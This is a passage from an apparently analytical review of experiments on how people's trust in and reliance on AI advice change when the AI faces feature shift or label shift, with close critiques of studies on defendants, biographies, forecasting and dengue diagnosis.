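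The paper treats the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own judgment of whether the AI was right. Someone sure that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. The low bets therefore show that people had come to doubt their ability to tell when the AI was right, even though they had largely relearned when to believe it.

Both shifts can produce confident errors. In the A/B example, the AI that reports the same high confidence for every prediction makes these errors mainly in group B after the feature shift and mainly in its positive predictions after the label shift. An AI that reported a separate confidence level for each group would warn the doctor under feature shift, but it would do so under label shift only if someone had corrected its scores for the new base rate.

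### Early and late errors

The timing of errors also affects trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 participants each saw 14 images with an AI's verdict on each. They played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. The AI made either no errors or one, which was always a false alarm. The error came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or mild according to ratings from a separate group.

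Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. After a final error, trust averaged 2.72 if the error was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. In the military setting, trust was about 0.9 points lower after a severe final error than after a mild one, but differences within the social media setting were not statistically significant. The interaction between timing and severity weakened when Freel and colleagues left out the participants who had seen no error (p = 0.08). One participant whose AI had failed on the first image wrote that it had gone "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

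After a lasting shift, the newest cases are always affected, so the conditions for low trust persist. A questionnaire given right after the first run of errors may measure trust at its lowest point, and the design of Freel and colleagues cannot show how long the drop would have lasted. The betting game is better evidence of persistence because it followed people for 45 further questions.

### Heeding the alarm and trusting the silence

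After a label shift, errors are unevenly split between false alarms and misses, which a single trust rating cannot capture. Researchers who study alarms, notably Joachim Meyer, distinguish compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on as normal when it is silent). This sense of reliance is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this text. A diagnostic AI's positive call is like an alarm, and its negative call is like silence. False alarms give people reason to comply less, and misses give them reason to rely less on silence.

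A falling base rate should therefore weaken belief in positive calls first. In the A/B example, the doctor should now expect five or six of the next ten positive calls to be wrong, where she used to expect one. That is strong evidence against positive calls, but she will gather it slowly because they have also become less frequent. She will now see about 51 patients before she has had ten positive calls, up from 20.

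Doctors order further tests after a positive call and often send the patient home after a negative one, so they find out about false alarms but remain unaware of many missed cases. This matters more when a disease becomes common, because negative calls become less reliable and the doctor may never learn of the errors that should have warned her.

In practice, compliance and reliance are not so separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task, and an automated aid for the monitoring that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Misses appeared to reduce only the students' reliance on the aid's silence. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did. If the same holds for diagnostic AI, a doctor who sees many false alarms after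 the base rate falls will also start to doubt the AI's negative calls, even though 98.5% of them are now correct.

This may not hold everywhere. Freel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's tolerance of false alarms depended on how serious the consequences of ignoring them seemed. The evidence on whether people distinguish the two types of error in algorithms is mixed and ambiguous, according to Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*.

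### Whether distrust stays where the errors are

After either shift, the doctor should distrust the AI in one area and keep trusting it elsewhere, but several experiments show that people find this hard. For example, distrust of the AI's alarms can spread to cases where it raises no alarm.

Erlei and colleagues asked 611 participants to predict how much water two fictional crops needed, given the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed. They made the task fairly easy for one crop by telling participants which of these mattered most. For the other crop, participants had to work out the rule themselves. Participants saw the AI's record on both crops over 20 past rounds and 10 practice rounds, then chose in each round whether to hand each crop's prediction to the AI.

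For some participants the AI was as accurate as possible on both crops. For others it was just as good on the easy crop but made systematic errors on the hard one. The second group handed over 35% of the easy predictions to the AI, compared with 46% in the first group, even though the AI's average error on the easy crop was about 2.5 units in both groups and the participants' own was about 8. In a version of the experiment where the weather left most outcomes predictable but occasionally caused large surprises, the shares were 41% and 52%.

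In that second version, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop did not change significantly. They seem to have known that its advice there was still good, but they used it less anyway. When the AI instead erred on the easy crop, participants sometimes delegated more of the hard predictions. They may have divided the work, keeping the crop they understood and leaving the other to the AI. Erlei and colleagues also found moderate evidence that people were more willing to delegate predictions for the hard crop when an otherwise ideal AI was always slightly wrong than when it was usually exact but occasionally far off.

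One version of the betting game gives an estimate of how much distrust spreads between types of question. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and confined the confident errors to one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over.

Biswas and colleagues tracked people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Participants used what appeared to be the same AI to check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about pictures, in varying orders. The AI was right in 30%, 60% and 90% of cases respectively. Participants who believed the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. The statistical model allowed each participant a separate baseline, since differences in people's general optimism about AI could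 produce this link by themselves.

The paper treats a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. Someone who has never seen an AI plan a trip may have little evidence besides its record in grammar, which is at least weak evidence of how well its makers built it. The participants in the crop experiment had much less reason to judge the AI by its record elsewhere, because they had seen 30 rounds of good predictions for the crop in question. The same is true of a doctor who has used the AI on group A for years.

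If the doctor's distrust spreads to advice that is still reliable, her accuracy falls more after label shift than after feature shift. In the A/B example, ignoring the AI altogether instead of following it selectively lowers her accuracy by about 5 percentage points after the feature shift and about 15 after the label shift. She may also find it harder to limit her distrust to the answers that deserve it after label shift, because she has to trust and distrust the same AI about the same kind of patient, depending on which answer it gives. Feature shift sometimes offers a marker of where the AI is unreliable, such as the patient's age. Participants in all three experiments on the spread of distrust had a similar marker, because the good and bad advice concerned different subjects, which they could tell apart by the name of the crop, the type of question or the task itself.

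## Inducing feature shift, and what people did

To study feature shift, an experimenter needs cases that differ from the AI's training data but whose outcomes depend on their features in the same way. The experimenter can withhold a range of one feature from the training data, take the test cases from another source, or degrade the inputs. All three methods change p(x), but they differ in what else they change.

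### How to make cases unfamiliar

Withholding a range of feature values from training comes closest to the definition of feature shift. For example, an experimenter might train a diagnostic model only on patients aged 25 or over, then test it on younger patients from the same records. Because the experimenter selects patients by age and not by diagnosis, a patient with given features is as likely to have the disease as in the full records, provided that age is one of those features. But younger patients may have the disease less often, and doctors may find them easier or harder to diagnose.

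One remedy is to keep the cases the same and change the model. One group of participants gets advice from a model trained on all ages, another gets advice from a model trained without younger patients, and both groups judge the same young patients. Any systematic difference between the groups then comes from the advice rather than the patients.

Taking cases from another source looks more like real deployment. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compares many image classifiers' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, includes satellite images from other places and times and wildlife photographs from other locations. But a new source can differ in many ways at once. Finlayson and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. If one hospital used a certain scanner mainly for emergencies, images from that scanner would be more likely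 to show a fracture there than at a hospital that used it for everyone. The same image would then imply a different risk at each hospital, which is a change in p(y|x).

With text, the correct label for the same input can also change. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, studied how people moderate online comments with an AI trained either on data from the same community or on different data. They note that communities have different rules, so moderators may delete a comment in one community and allow it in another. When they ran a version of their model on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. Unfamiliar language could explain this, but so could a lower base rate of toxic comments, which reduces the positive predictive value even if the language is the same.

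Degrading the inputs, for example by blurring photographs, lets each case serve as its own control. The outcomes stay the same, so the base rate does too. But damaged inputs carry less information, which can change p(y|x). In the fever example from the first section, 450 of 500 sick patients and 150 of 500 healthy ones had fever. If a faulty thermometer gives the wrong answer for a fifth of patients, it will show fever in 370 of the sick and 190 of the healthy. The share of patients with a fever reading who are sick falls from 75% to 66%, and the share of sick patients with a fever reading falls from 90% to 74%. Both conditional distributions have changed, so this is neither feature shift nor label shift.

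The problem is smaller for photographs, because a badly blurred picture rarely matches any clear one, so there is usually no earlier p(y|x) for it to conflict with. But participants can see the blur, and it makes the task harder for them, so those who trust the AI less on blurred pictures may be responding to the blur and not to any change in the advice.

### Young defendants and short biographies

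In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) used three tasks and, in each, withheld a range of one feature's values from the AI's training data. Most earlier experiments had split their data at random into training and test sets, so participants saw only the kind of case the AI had learned from. In those experiments, people with AI advice seldom did better than the AI alone. Liu and colleagues thought people might contribute more on cases unfamiliar to the AI, where it would make mistakes that people could recognise.

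Two of the three tasks concerned defendants in the American justice system. In the first, ICPSR, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be rearrested. In the second, COMPAS, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They saw seven facts about each defendant, including age, race and criminal record. In the third task, BIOS, they read a short online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Liu and colleagues chose these five professions because a classifier often confused them.

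They set three criteria for the feature that would separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones:

- The split had to make sense to people. Splitting biographies by their number of punctuation marks would not.
- The AI had to be noticeably less accurate on the unfamiliar side. Gender failed this test, because it made a difference of only about 1 percentage point in ICPSR and 3 in BIOS.
- The feature had to be spread smoothly over its range, so that the experimenters could choose between several splits. Prior arrests and prior convictions failed because too many defendants had the same value.

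Age met all three criteria for defendants, and length met them for biographies. Liu and colleagues divided the cases into ten equal bins and looked for the split that would most reduce the AI's accuracy. For ICPSR, they considered training on the younger half of the defendants, on those aged 25 to 36, or on those aged 25 and over, and chose the last. For COMPAS, they trained on defendants aged 26 and over, and for biographies, on those of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unfamiliar cases.

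The models were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature or word, so their failures are fairly easy to understand. In the models for defendants, each value of a feature had its own weight, so an age group missing from the training data would have no learned weight. A short biography gives the model fewer weights to add up.

For each task, Liu and colleagues assigned 1,296 crowdworkers in the United States to six groups of 216. Each participant judged 20 test cases, 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar. A control group never saw the AI's predictions. Two groups saw predictions with explanations only on five or six practice cases, and the other three groups saw them on the test cases as well. The explanations highlighted the features that mattered most to the prediction. In an interactive version, participants could also change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography,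 and see whether the prediction changed.

The table shows how accurate the control group and the AI were on the same cases. Guessing would give 50% in ICPSR and COMPAS and 20% in BIOS.

| | People alone, familiar cases | AI alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
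| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

### A smaller gap between people and the AI

The main outcome was accuracy gain, the participant's accuracy minus the AI's on the same cases. On familiar cases it was negative in every group and every task, so participants would have done better to copy the AI. On unfamiliar biographies it was still negative in every group. On unfamiliar defendants it was positive in four of the six groups in ICPSR and one in COMPAS, but never statistically significantly. But in nearly every group, it was significantly higher on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

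This improvement is weak evidence about how people used the advice, because it also occurred in the control group. In ICPSR, the control group's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points below the AI's on familiar cases and 0.9 points above it on unfamiliar ones. The control group was 5 points less accurate on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, while the AI was 13.4 points less accurate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could narrow just because the AI gets worse.

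Live advice made participants more accurate in BIOS, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. In the two tasks about defendants, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the six groups on either kind of case. On familiar defendants in ICPSR, always following the AI would have made participants 7.5 points more accurate than the control group, so those with live advice missed a real benefit. On unfamiliar defendants, they had almost nothing to gain because the AI was barely more accurate than chance.

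### Why agreement fell for defendants but not for biographies

Participants gave the AI's answer about 10 percentage points less often for unfamiliar defendants than for familiar ones. For biographies, agreement was slightly higher on the unfamiliar cases, usually by less than 2 points. The change also took a different form in each task:

| On unfamiliar cases, compared with familiar ones | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
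|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the AI was right | Lower in five of six groups | No significant change | Higher in five of six groups |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | Lower in all six groups | Lower in three of six groups | No significant change, except in the control group |

Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised more of the AI's mistakes on young defendants. They also suggest that a long biography made people confident enough to overrule the AI even when it was right, while a biography too short to judge from made them turn to the AI.

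The control group's results cast doubt on both explanations. These participants never saw a prediction, so they could not recognise the AI's mistakes or rely on it for help. Yet in ICPSR they too gave the same answer as the AI less often for unfamiliar defendants, and in BIOS they matched its correct predictions more often for short biographies. Much of the pattern must therefore come from people's own judgments, which coincided with the AI's more often in some cases than in others.

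The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much they coincided. On familiar defendants, participants' answers matched the AI's about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Call this rate g. With two possible answers, a person is right if they agree with a correct prediction or disagree with a wrong one. For the control group in ICPSR,

0.684 × g + 0.316 × (1 − g) = 0.609

which makes g about 80%. On this estimate, people who had no access to the AI gave its answer for four familiar defendants out of five. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, the figure would have been 54%.

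People and the AI probably agreed so often because they relied on the same facts. The three features most strongly related to the outcome in ICPSR were earlier failures to appear in court, prior arrests and prior convictions. Participants who had seen the AI's explanations mostly named these as the features that had influenced them. People and the AI would both misjudge a defendant who looked risky on these facts but behaved well. Young defendants have had less time to build up a record, so these facts may be less informative about them, and people and the AI may then make different mistakes.

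Accuracy alone would lead us to expect a different result for biographies. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, people and the AI would both be right on about 53% of long biographies (0.635 × 0.841) and 52% of short ones (0.684 × 0.766), because people's improvement almost cancels out the AI's decline. Agreement would therefore have stayed nearly constant even if everyone had ignored the AI.

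Only the three groups with live advice can show whether reliance changed, and their results are mixed. In COMPAS, agreement fell significantly in only one of them. On unfamiliar cases, only one of the three groups in each dataset agreed significantly more often with correct predictions than with wrong ones, so there is little evidence that people who saw the advice were good at recognizing when it was wrong. In BIOS, participants who saw simple explanations throughout agreed with the AI significantly more often on short biographies, which fits the idea that people seek help when a text gives them too little information.

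People followed some bad advice. On unfamiliar ICPSR defendants, all three groups with live advice agreed with wrong predictions more often than the control group did, and the same was true of short biographies. Agreement with wrong predictions about defendants was highest in the group with the most interactive explanations. These results don't show whether people relied on the AI less when cases were unfamiliar. Testing that would require comparing how much live advice raised agreement above the control group's level on familiar cases with how much it did so on unfamiliar ones, but Liu and colleagues tested the effect of advice on each kind of case separately.

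A pilot study suggests why people disagreed with the AI. Fifteen people thought aloud as they made predictions, and they tended to reject the AI's answer when its explanation clashed with their intuition. One did not see why a violent offence should count as a sign that a defendant would obey the terms of release. Another dismissed a drug offence as minor, although the AI treated it as a sign of risk. The reasons Liu and colleagues report from these sessions concern the AI's logic, not the defendant's age or the length of the text.

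### What else changed with age and length

The experiment still has an advantage over most research on the subject, because it measured how well people did alone on both kinds of case. Unaided participants were about 5 points less accurate on young defendants and about 5 points more accurate on short biographies, so the cases unfamiliar to the AI were also harder for people in one task and easier in the other. People who are less sure of their own answers have more reason to accept advice, so a change in difficulty could alter reliance even if the AI were equally familiar with every case. Giving two differently trained models to people who judge the same young defendants would avoid this problem.

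Liu and colleagues also balanced the labels within each bin of the test data so that, for example, half of the defendants in every age bin had violated their terms of release or reoffended. Balancing removes any difference in base rates between the familiar and unfamiliar test cases, so the fall in accuracy cannot be due to young defendants reoffending more or less often than older ones. It also makes accuracy the plain average of the AI's sensitivity and specificity.

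But balancing also changes p(y|x), because it removes cases according to their outcome. If 30% of older defendants and 40% of younger ones originally violated their terms, bringing both shares to 50% multiplies the odds of a violation by 7/3 for the older group and by 3/2 for the younger. If two defendants on either side of the cut-off each had a 35% chance of a violation before balancing, the older one's chance is 56% afterwards and the younger one's is 45%.

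So the familiar test cases are not quite in-distribution either. If the training data kept their original base rates, the familiar cases had an artificial label shift, and the unfamiliar ones had both label shift and feature shift. How much this matters depends on how far the original base rates were from 50% and how much they varied with age or length.

A third problem is that the experimenters chose the cases to make the AI's decline look large, because they wanted to see whether people would behave differently when the AI did much worse. They first chose the split that produced the largest gap in the AI's accuracy. They then drew samples of 180 familiar and 180 unfamiliar cases using five random seeds and kept the seed with the largest gap. The largest of five independent draws is, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the true value. In ICPSR, the AI's accuracy on a sample of 180 has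 a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the difference between two samples has a standard error of about 5.

Choosing the best of five seeds should therefore account for about 6 of the 13.4 points in the ICPSR gap shown in the table, and about 5 of the 7.5 points in the BIOS gap. Liu and colleagues mention that the familiar ICPSR cases in the final sample were easier for the AI than those in the full test set, which this kind of selection would produce.

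Participants still received the advice that the accuracy figures describe, so the selection does not invalidate comparisons between groups. But withholding young defendants or short biographies would normally reduce the AI's accuracy by less than the table suggests. The selection may also have affected the results for people. If the defendants who are easy for the AI to judge also tend to be easy for people, a sample of familiar cases that overstates the AI's accuracy will overstate people's accuracy too. This could account for some of the 5-point drop in unaided accuracy on young defendants.

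Finally, the split sharply separates familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, while in practice new patients or defendants often differ from the old ones by degrees. Liu and colleagues chose the sharp division because cases just outside the training range might hardly differ from those inside it. The participants were also crowdworkers rather than judges, who might have found young defendants easier to assess or been more willing to overrule the AI.

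### Choosing in advance where to trust the AI

Lai and colleagues gave people a different way to limit their reliance. Instead of judging comments one at a time, their 240 participants searched a collection of comments, looked at the AI's behaviour on the results, and chose keywords that marked where it could be trusted. If a comment contained one of the keywords and the AI classified it as toxic, the system would report it. The doctor in the earlier example has to make a similar decision when she follows the AI for one group of patients and not for another, but these participants had to decide where to trust the AI before it was put to use.

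When the AI had been trained on the community's own data, combining it with people's keywords worked better than using either alone. When it had been trained on different data, adding the keywords still improved the AI's precision (positive predictive value), but the combination did worse than the keywords alone.

The improvement in precision is weaker evidence of good judgment about the AI than it seems, because precision rises with the share of comments that are toxic. An AI that catches 80% of toxic comments and clears 90% of harmless ones has a precision of 47% if 10% of all comments are toxic, but 89% on comments containing a certain insult if half of those are toxic. A participant could therefore raise the AI's precision by choosing words that are common in toxic comments, without knowing where the AI was reliable. This matters when testing whether people can detect the effects of feature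 shift, though a moderator may not care.

### An apparent conflict over reliance

The other experiment that bears directly on the question seems to contradict the results for defendants. *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied covariate shift and, according to Lai and colleagues, found that people relied on the AI more on out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. Lai and colleagues call this surprising but give neither the task nor the size of the effect, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the finding.

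The two results may not conflict. As the Ames example showed, agreement can fall just because a person's first answers match the AI's less often, even if reliance rises. Suppose a person's first answers match the AI's in 80 of 100 cases, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 4 of the other 20 (20%). They end up agreeing in 84 cases. If first answers match in only 65 cases and the person switches in 14 of the other 35 (40%), they end up agreeing in 79. Liu and colleagues measured final agreement without first asking for an unaided answer, so their results cannot rule this out.

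Participants may also have differed in what they knew about the shift. Liu and colleagues say that people in Chiang and Yin's study were aware of it, but the task instructions Liu and colleagues reproduce from their own experiment do not mention a shift. Awareness alone is an unlikely explanation, since people who know that the AI is outside its training range should be more cautious about its advice. But it might also make people doubt themselves, if they take it to mean that the cases are unusual for everyone. A later section discusses whether warnings make people more careful.

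Task difficulty is a more plausible reason for greater reliance. People who find the unfamiliar cases hard are less confident in their own answers and may turn to the AI when it is least reliable. Liu and colleagues explain the results for short biographies this way, though the evidence there is thin. The explanation also fits Lu and Yin's finding that disagreement does little to reduce reliance when people are unsure of themselves. However, unaided participants did worse on young defendants too, yet agreement with the AI fell. But difficulty depends on people's confidence as well as their performance, and someone who relies on simple ideas about crime and youth may be just as sure about a young defendant as about an older one.

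Of these explanations, the distinction between agreement and reliance needs the fewest assumptions, and the control group independently supports it. The other two could still account for some of the difference. Results varied by task even within Liu and colleagues' experiment, so neither study is enough to conclude that people generally rely on an AI more, or less, under feature shift.

### Taking a rule for combining forecasts to a new topic

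Even people who had learned exactly how much weight to give the AI might need a different weight elsewhere. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examined this with forecasts from people and from OpenAI's language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Nobody in the study received advice. Byun and Wilder used a statistical formula to combine the two forecasts:

estimate = β₀ + β₁ × human forecast + β₂ × AI forecast

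They estimated the three coefficients from all topics except one, then tested the formula on the remaining one. For comparison, they fitted the same formula to half of the questions on that topic and tested it on the other half. The difference between the two errors measures how much worse or better the formula predicts when its coefficients come from other topics.

One set of forecasts covered the results of 43 social science survey experiments. For seven of the ten topics, the weights from other topics gave a larger error than the topic's own weights, although two of these differences were small compared with the variation between repeated splits of the data. The increase was clearest for experiments on immigration attitudes, where the mean squared error was about six times as large (0.00294 instead of 0.00047), and on race and ethnicity, where it was nearly seven times as large (0.00262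 instead of 0.00039). Byun and Wilder single out a third topic, the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, which had the largest absolute increase, but that result is less certain because the error varied widely between splits.

The second set came from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events and economic or other data. Here, weights from other topics sometimes produced lower error than the topic's own. For questions about closing prices, the error was 0.178 with weights from other topics and 0.343 with the topic's own, perhaps because the other topics supplied more data for estimating the weights. These figures may be unreliable, because the original human forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would score 0.25 if outcomes are coded as 0 or 1. Either the forecasters were very inaccurate or the forecasts were matched to outcomes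 incorrectly.

A new topic is not necessarily a pure feature shift. The formula estimates the average outcome for each pair of human and AI forecasts. If a new topic changed only how common each pair was, the true average for each pair would stay the same, and a formula that fitted well everywhere would still work. The formula failed on immigration and race, so either a straight-line formula fits badly for the forecasts on those topics, or the same forecasts now imply different outcomes. Byun and Wilder's comparison does not show which. A change of hospital is ambiguous in the same way, because the patients may be unfamiliar or the scanner may be used differently.

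To predict when the old weights would fail, Byun and Wilder tried dividing the covariance of the human and AI forecasts by the variance of the AI forecasts, which requires no outcome data. This measure was unreliable. It rose by 0.34 for immigration attitudes and 0.40 for race, where the old weights did badly, but by 0.77 for experiments on political representation, where the old weights did slightly better than the topic's own weights.

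The same paper has a theoretical result that is relevant to the defendants. Someone who is unsure how good an AI is can still be certain of gaining from it if its forecasts are at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with their own. If the errors are positively correlated, a gain is certain only when the AI is more informative or the person's own judgment is noisier. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 in ForecastBench and 0.22 in the survey experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the language model's errors differ from people's. They tried 12 combinations of prompt and dataset and list correlations for eight, of which only four lowered the correlation. Only one of the 12 made it negative, which was telling the model to go against typical forecasters on the survey experiments.

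In ICPSR, people were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes on young defendants than on older ones, although the AI made more mistakes on young defendants. This suggests that people's errors on young defendants were less closely correlated with the AI's, which in theory makes combining the two more promising. But the AI was right about young defendants only 55% of the time, so its advice could add little, and participants who saw it were not significantly more accurate than those who did not. The AI was more accurate on older defendants, but people already made most of the same mistakes.

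## Inducing label shift, and what people did

To create a label shift, experimenters make an outcome more or less common in the test cases than in the AI's training data, without changing the distribution of features within each outcome, p(x|y). They can resample the training data, or keep the same AI and change the mix of cases that participants see. Either way, they must pick cases at random within each outcome, because any other rule could change p(x|y).

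### Two ways to change a base rate

Suppose a researcher has the records of 5,000 sick and 5,000 healthy patients. She trains one model on all of them and another after discarding eight of every nine sick patients at random, which leaves the disease in 10% of the records. Both models then advise on the same new patients, as in the two-model design for feature shift. If she discarded the mildest cases instead, the remaining sick patients would look sicker than those in the test, so the shift would no longer be purely a label shift.

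Developers also resample for practical reasons. When an outcome is rare, they often discard common cases or duplicate rare ones so that the model learns to predict it. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* examines how this changes the probabilities a model estimates, and proposes a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. Without such a correction, label shift affects the model's estimates as soon as it is deployed.

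The experimenter can instead change the mix of cases, using a single model and a pool of patients with known diagnoses. She draws sick and healthy patients separately, perhaps 50 of each for one group of participants and 10 sick and 90 healthy for another. This is closer to what happens when a disease goes out of season, but it also changes the participants' task, since the second group has fewer sick patients to find.

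A model retrained on data in which the disease is rare will classify fewer patients as positive, so its sensitivity falls and its specificity rises, whereas a fixed model keeps the same sensitivity and specificity.

Low base rates also leave few misses to study. If 10 of 100 patients are sick and the AI catches 88% of sick patients, it misses about one per session, and in 28% of sessions it misses none. Adding more cases that the AI gets wrong would solve this, but those cases tend to have misleading features, so adding them would change p(x|y). A safer method is to fix the number of errors within each outcome at its expected value, here one miss and eleven false alarms, and draw the cases at random within those limits. This reduces chance variation without making the patients less typical.

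### Two models for three diseases

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, by Nick von Felten and three colleagues, describes an experiment that used the retraining method. The 46 participants, lay people in the United Kingdom, saw which of ten symptoms each fictitious patient had and diagnosed a common cold, influenza or dengue (a tropical viral fever).

The researchers simulated patients by starting with a disease and generating symptoms from it. For each symptom, they counted how many of four medical websites listed it for the disease, turned the count into a probability, and used that probability to decide at random whether a patient had the symptom. For example, three of the four listed a runny nose for dengue, so its probability lay between 51% and 75%. They generated 100,000 patients with each disease and chose ten symptoms that did not point to a single disease. Because the symptoms depended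 only on the disease, the researchers could change how common each disease was without changing p(x|y).

They then trained two random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees, on about 107,000 patients each. The balanced model's training data had 35,549 patients with each disease. The unbalanced model's had 95,979 patients with dengue (90%) and 10,862 with a cold or influenza. These published counts don't quite match the stated procedure, because setting aside a fifth of the patients for testing should have left only 80,000 with dengue. But the imbalance was clearly large, and the researchers randomly chose which cold and influenza patients to keep, so up to this point the shift changed how common each disease was without systematically changing the patients within each disease.

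The odds rule from the first section gives an idea of its size. If colds and influenza were equally common in the unbalanced data, training on that data should multiply the odds of dengue versus a cold by about 18. If the balanced model gave a patient a 60% chance of a cold, 30% of influenza and 10% of dengue, the unbalanced model should give the same patient a 66% chance of dengue.

The unbalanced model was 95.0% accurate on its own training data, but always answering dengue would have been right 90% of the time. It was 73.2% accurate on the shared test set, compared with 81.9% for the balanced model.

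Participants read that a company was testing two screening tools in Europe. They also read that the common cold is the most prevalent human disease, that influenza is common, and that dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. The instructions did not mention the training data. Each participant judged 60 patients with each tool, in random order, following the two-step procedure. For each tool, the researchers had randomly picked 30 patients whom the model diagnosed correctly and 30 whom it misdiagnosed.

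### Less willing to switch, but no better at choosing when

| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right (RAIR) | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 58% | 75% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 42% | 25% |

Both differences between the models were statistically significant, and the difference in RAIR was much larger. Von Felten and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their RAIR and RSR exceeded 33%, which they treated as chance level. With the unbalanced model, 39 of the 46 participants mostly kept their own answers, and nobody had a RAIR above 33%. With the balanced model, 20 exceeded 33% on both measures, 11 relied mainly on the AI, and 7 relied mainly on themselves.

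The paper suggests that people noticed the unbalanced model's systematic errors and that some then stopped relying on it even when it was right. The averages fit the second part of this explanation better than the first. Participants accepted the unbalanced model's wrong advice about twice as often as its right advice, which is a score of about 0.5 on the index introduced earlier, where 1 means no discrimination. With the balanced model they accepted right advice somewhat more often than wrong, for a score of about 1.3. These figures are rough because they compare averages of ratios that rest on different numbers of cases for each person, but they provide no evidence that participants could tell which of the unbalanced model's answers to reject.

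### A rare disease that was common in the experiment

Participants had also been told that dengue was very rare, which gave them another reason to reject the unbalanced model's advice. Suppose one patient in 10,000 had dengue, and the AI was 20 times as likely to diagnose it in someone who had it as in someone who did not. Only about one in 500 of its dengue diagnoses would then be correct. Someone who believed the instructions should have rejected nearly all dengue diagnoses from either model, but doing so lowered their RAIR whenever the patient had dengue.

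How often that happened is unclear. The paper says the balanced condition had an even spread of diseases and the unbalanced condition over-sampled dengue cases. It refers readers to the appendix, but the appendix does not break down patients by true disease.

The accuracy figures allow an estimate of how many dengue patients were in the unbalanced condition. Suppose the three diseases were equally common in the test set, the unbalanced model recognised every dengue patient, and its only errors were diagnosing dengue in some cold and influenza patients. Dengue patients would then make up about 46% of its correct diagnoses (33.3/73.2) and none of its wrong ones. A sample of 30 correct and 30 wrong diagnoses would include about 14 dengue patients, compared with the 20 expected in the balanced condition, but the AI would diagnose dengue in about 44 of the 60. If so, the unbalanced condition had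 more dengue advice but fewer dengue patients than the balanced condition.

Choosing half of the cases from the AI's errors also changed the mix of symptoms among patients with each disease. Patients whom the unbalanced model misdiagnosed were 2.7 times as likely to enter the experiment as those it diagnosed correctly. For the balanced model, they were 4.5 times as likely. Patients with misleading symptoms were therefore too common in both conditions, and to different degrees.

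One advantage of this procedure is that both models were right exactly half the time, so participants could not have responded to a difference in overall accuracy. But each model came with its own set of patients, so the experiment lost the main benefit of retraining, which is that people can judge the same patients with different advice. Some of the difference in reliance may therefore come from differences between the patients.

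A third of the balanced model's training patients had dengue, which is also far too many for Europe. So both models were shifted, at least from the participants' point of view. Participants compared one tool that diagnosed a supposedly very rare disease fairly often with another that diagnosed it most of the time.

Their use of the base rates was inconsistent, however. The published regression implies the following shares of answers, which leave out any trend over the session:

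| | Common cold | Influenza | Dengue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model, before advice | 39% | 37% | 25% |
| Balanced model, after advice | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Unbalanced model, before advice | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Unbalanced model, after advice | 31% | 35% | 34% |

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants diagnosed dengue in about a quarter of the patients. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that participants did not neglect the base rate of dengue, because they chose it less often than a cold. That is weak evidence when the disease had only six reported local cases. Since participants diagnosed dengue so often themselves, its rarity can hardly be the only reason they rejected the AI's dengue advice. They may also have distrusted the tool because it kept giving the same answer, an effect the researchers had predicted.

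### More dengue answers as the session went on

Dengue answers became more common during the session with the unbalanced model, even among first answers, where the odds of answering dengue rather than a cold rose by about 11% for each unit of time in the regression. With the balanced model, the odds of answering dengue fell by 10% per unit. The paper does not define the unit, but it must cover many trials, since a 10% fall per trial would have nearly eliminated dengue answers by the sixtieth trial.

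The paper interprets the rise as a human bias that a biased AI made worse, with people coming to associate vague symptoms with dengue. A more charitable explanation is that participants may have reasonably suspected an outbreak after seeing a screening tool diagnose dengue repeatedly. The published procedure mentions no feedback on the true diagnoses, so the AI's answers were their main clue to how common each disease was among these patients. Asking participants during the session how common they thought dengue was would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

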